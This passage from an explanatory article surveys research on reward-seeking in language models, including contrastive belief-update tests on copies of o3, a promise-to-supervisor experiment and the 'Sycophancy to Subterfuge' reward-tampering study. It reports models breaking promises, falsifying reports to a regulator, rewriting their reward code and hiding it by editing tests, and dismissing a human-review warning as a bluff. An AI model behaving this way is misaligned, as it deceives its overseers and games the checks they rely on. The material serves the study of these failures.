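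A narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why this model became so much more responsive to the grader's preferences in programming style, because the documents never mentioned editing tests. This is good evidence that rewarding one kind of cheating in training can produce a more general tendency. The effect was much smaller in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, where the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately formed the impression that this model had a weaker tendency to cheat.

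### The grader's pull during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four copies of o3, taken at points from early to late in its capabilities training. From each copy they made 36 versions, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three coding styles and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten of the sets placed the programming inside a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but they scored only the style of the code.

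Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. This is evidence against the idea that later copies were simply more likely to act on anything they had read, because those gaps should then have grown too.

The increase was uneven. On the ten sets with moral conflicts, the probability of a rise was above 95 percent in 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader. On another set, which combined programming with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely fell than rose.

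Later copies also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, almost always citing what they said about the grader. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the late copy recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks, does not recall that OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, and uses single ones. A belief about the grader guided its behaviour, but it did not knowingly side with the grader against its developers. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which preference the model recalls during a programming task. The trend remained when the researchers counted only runs in which the model correctly recalled the documents in its reasoning. On the ten sets with moral conflicts, however, this left at most 1.1 percent of the early copy's runs, so it is a weak check.

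### A promise to a supervisor

Another experiment tests a more important choice than the use of quotation marks. The model has a programming task that it can complete only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It must then either break the promise or fail the task.

One version of each copy learned, from documents, that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, in about 300 runs per version.

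| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late copy was less honest than the early one under one belief and more honest under the other, so a general decline in honesty can't explain the result. The same pattern appeared in a second exercise, where the model faced pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

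Before it read any documents, the late copy already broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so the figures don't show that the documents taught it to lie. The large change came from the opposite belief, which made it keep its promise in most runs. Both beliefs made the early copy break its promise much less often than it had at the start. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent whatever they said about the grader, so the difference between the two versions is more informative than either rate alone.

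All of this comes from a single training run, and vigji did not find the same effect in Olmo 3. The o3 copies also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released.

### Why not put it in the prompt?

Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would take much less work than training on thousands of documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that the prompt method worked well when the researchers had instructed the model to please a particular party. Without such instructions, both the early and the late copy of o3 favoured the grader, but the late copy's preference was not consistently stronger, and in several comparisons it was weaker. A newer model, GPT-5.5, went from clearly favouring the grader to slightly opposing it when the researchers added one line that labelled the task a "subtle bug".

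The two methods therefore give conflicting results on whether o3 became more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues trust the documents, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase and only the documents showed an increase. That argument is close to circular, but they have better reasons. Models sometimes recognise a conflict stated in the prompt as a test and choose the answer the tester seems to want. The late copy was also worse at following prompt instructions on a benchmark unrelated to graders, which would shrink its gaps whatever its goal.

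Documents may also stop working if more capable models become better at recognising false beliefs, which the researchers think may happen. They scanned roughly 80,000 runs and found only one in which a model wondered in writing whether what it had learned about the grader was a trick, but a model could have doubts without writing them down.

### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

Alignment researchers disagree about how to interpret this kind of sensitivity. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex continues after its original purpose is gone. For example, a coding assistant may keep overstating its success even after acknowledging that the user dislikes this, whereas a model that flexibly pursued the user's approval would stop.

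Højmark and colleagues found that copies of the same network, with the same history of reward, did opposite things after reading opposite documents, which fixed reflexes don't explain. In the discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, but maintains that many of their everyday faults are reflexes; the same model can both adapt in this way and have such reflexes.

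The claim that the models plan how to earn reward needs stronger evidence. A model could produce the gap in coding style by following a rule such as "recall what graders like and do that", without predicting the consequences. Even in the promise test, the documents described situations much like the exercise, so the model could match one to the other. A more demanding experiment would teach a model something about its grader that it could use only by working out several unfamiliar steps. If the model took those steps, and took different ones when its belief changed, a simple rule would be a much less likely explanation.

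Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted by a reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes internal representations of being graded. When Anthropic suppressed these representations, the model earned less reward in some training environments, so they do influence behaviour. But the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour. The intervention resembles those on Sokoban networks, although it altered habits that graders encourage rather than a plan for earning reward.

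### Rewriting the reward

A model that pursued reward above all might go further and change the program that calculates it. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic study. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code for its own reward, which it had not had in training.

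The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 runs, or about one in 730. In 7 of those runs, it also edited the tests that might have exposed the change. A comparison model that had not trained on the series never tampered in 100,000 runs. At the trained model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so training on milder gaming made tampering more likely, though still very rare.

The low rate of tampering doesn't show that the model was indifferent to reward, because it may rarely have thought of changing the code or may have had some reason not to. Højmark and colleagues' measure can detect a model that tries to please its grader without touching the code, which a count of tampering would miss.

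Tampering can also become common when training rewards it directly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training environments with loopholes, one of which lets the model alter its score. Models often learned to exploit such loopholes without being told to, but what they learned carried over to other environments only to a limited extent. Like the boat in the lagoon, a model that has learned to write a high number in a score field may have only a habit.

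### Do these models meet Turner's definition?

Turner describes a reward optimizer as a model that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Turner's later prediction also requires the model to try to influence the reward signal. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Denison and colleagues found a model that meets this standard. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* did influence the signal, but in only 0.14 percent of runs, and it never had to choose between reward and finishing a task.

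The experiments on coding style can't meet the definition, because the model completes the task in either style. The promise test comes closer to meeting it, but honesty could also explain the result. When the late copy believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it avoided breaking its promise in 91 percent of runs, well above the 70 percent that Turner's prediction requires. This normally meant leaving the task unfinished, so the model may have been choosing reward over the task, but an honest model would have done the same. In the version with the opposite belief, the model gave up honesty and finished the task, so it didn't have to choose between reward and the task.

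*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests a more direct conflict. The prompt asks the model for a number, but it also contains a hint that a different kind of number will earn the reward. The late copy of o3 followed the hint more often than the early copy or the released model did. It even decoded a hint written in a programming language known for being unreadable. When the prompt warned that people would review every run that exploited the hint, the late copy still sometimes exploited it, and in some cases it had reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

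This fits the definition better than anything in the promise test, since the model gives up the requested answer for the rewarded one. But it is one artificial task, and a model might mistake an odd hint for part of the puzzle. Following the hint also doesn't change how the reward is calculated, so it wouldn't satisfy Turner's prediction.

None of these experiments shows whether a model values reward for its own sake. A schemer that wanted a good score only to protect its influence after training would also follow its beliefs about the grader, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Redwood's proposed "honest test" might distinguish the two, but the discussion of the toy environment explains that it would be hard to run on this model because almost any question about reward led the late copy into long reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think.

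### Why a game network can't take the test

The contrastive test requires that researchers be able to change a model's belief about the grader without rewarding new actions. They can't do this with the agent that steers the boat in CoastRunners, because it can't read documents and has no concept of a grader. They could award points for something else and train it further, but that would directly reinforce new steering, so a change in behaviour would show only that the training had worked.

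Editing activations wouldn't get around this. Mini and colleagues could change a maze network's target because the network represented the cheese's location. The contrastive test would require a representation of what earns reward, separate from the cheese itself, and nobody has shown that such networks have one. The lever-pulling networks come closer to allowing the test because they receive their reward as an input. But changing that input tests how they respond to rewards already received, not whether they act on a belief about what a grader will reward.

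The language models that learned to walk into the water in a text gridworld are better candidates for testing this. Researchers could train one copy on documents stating that the grader rewards reaching the island's goal, and another on documents stating that it rewards ending the game quickly. If only the first copy changed course, its route would depend on what it believed about the grader.
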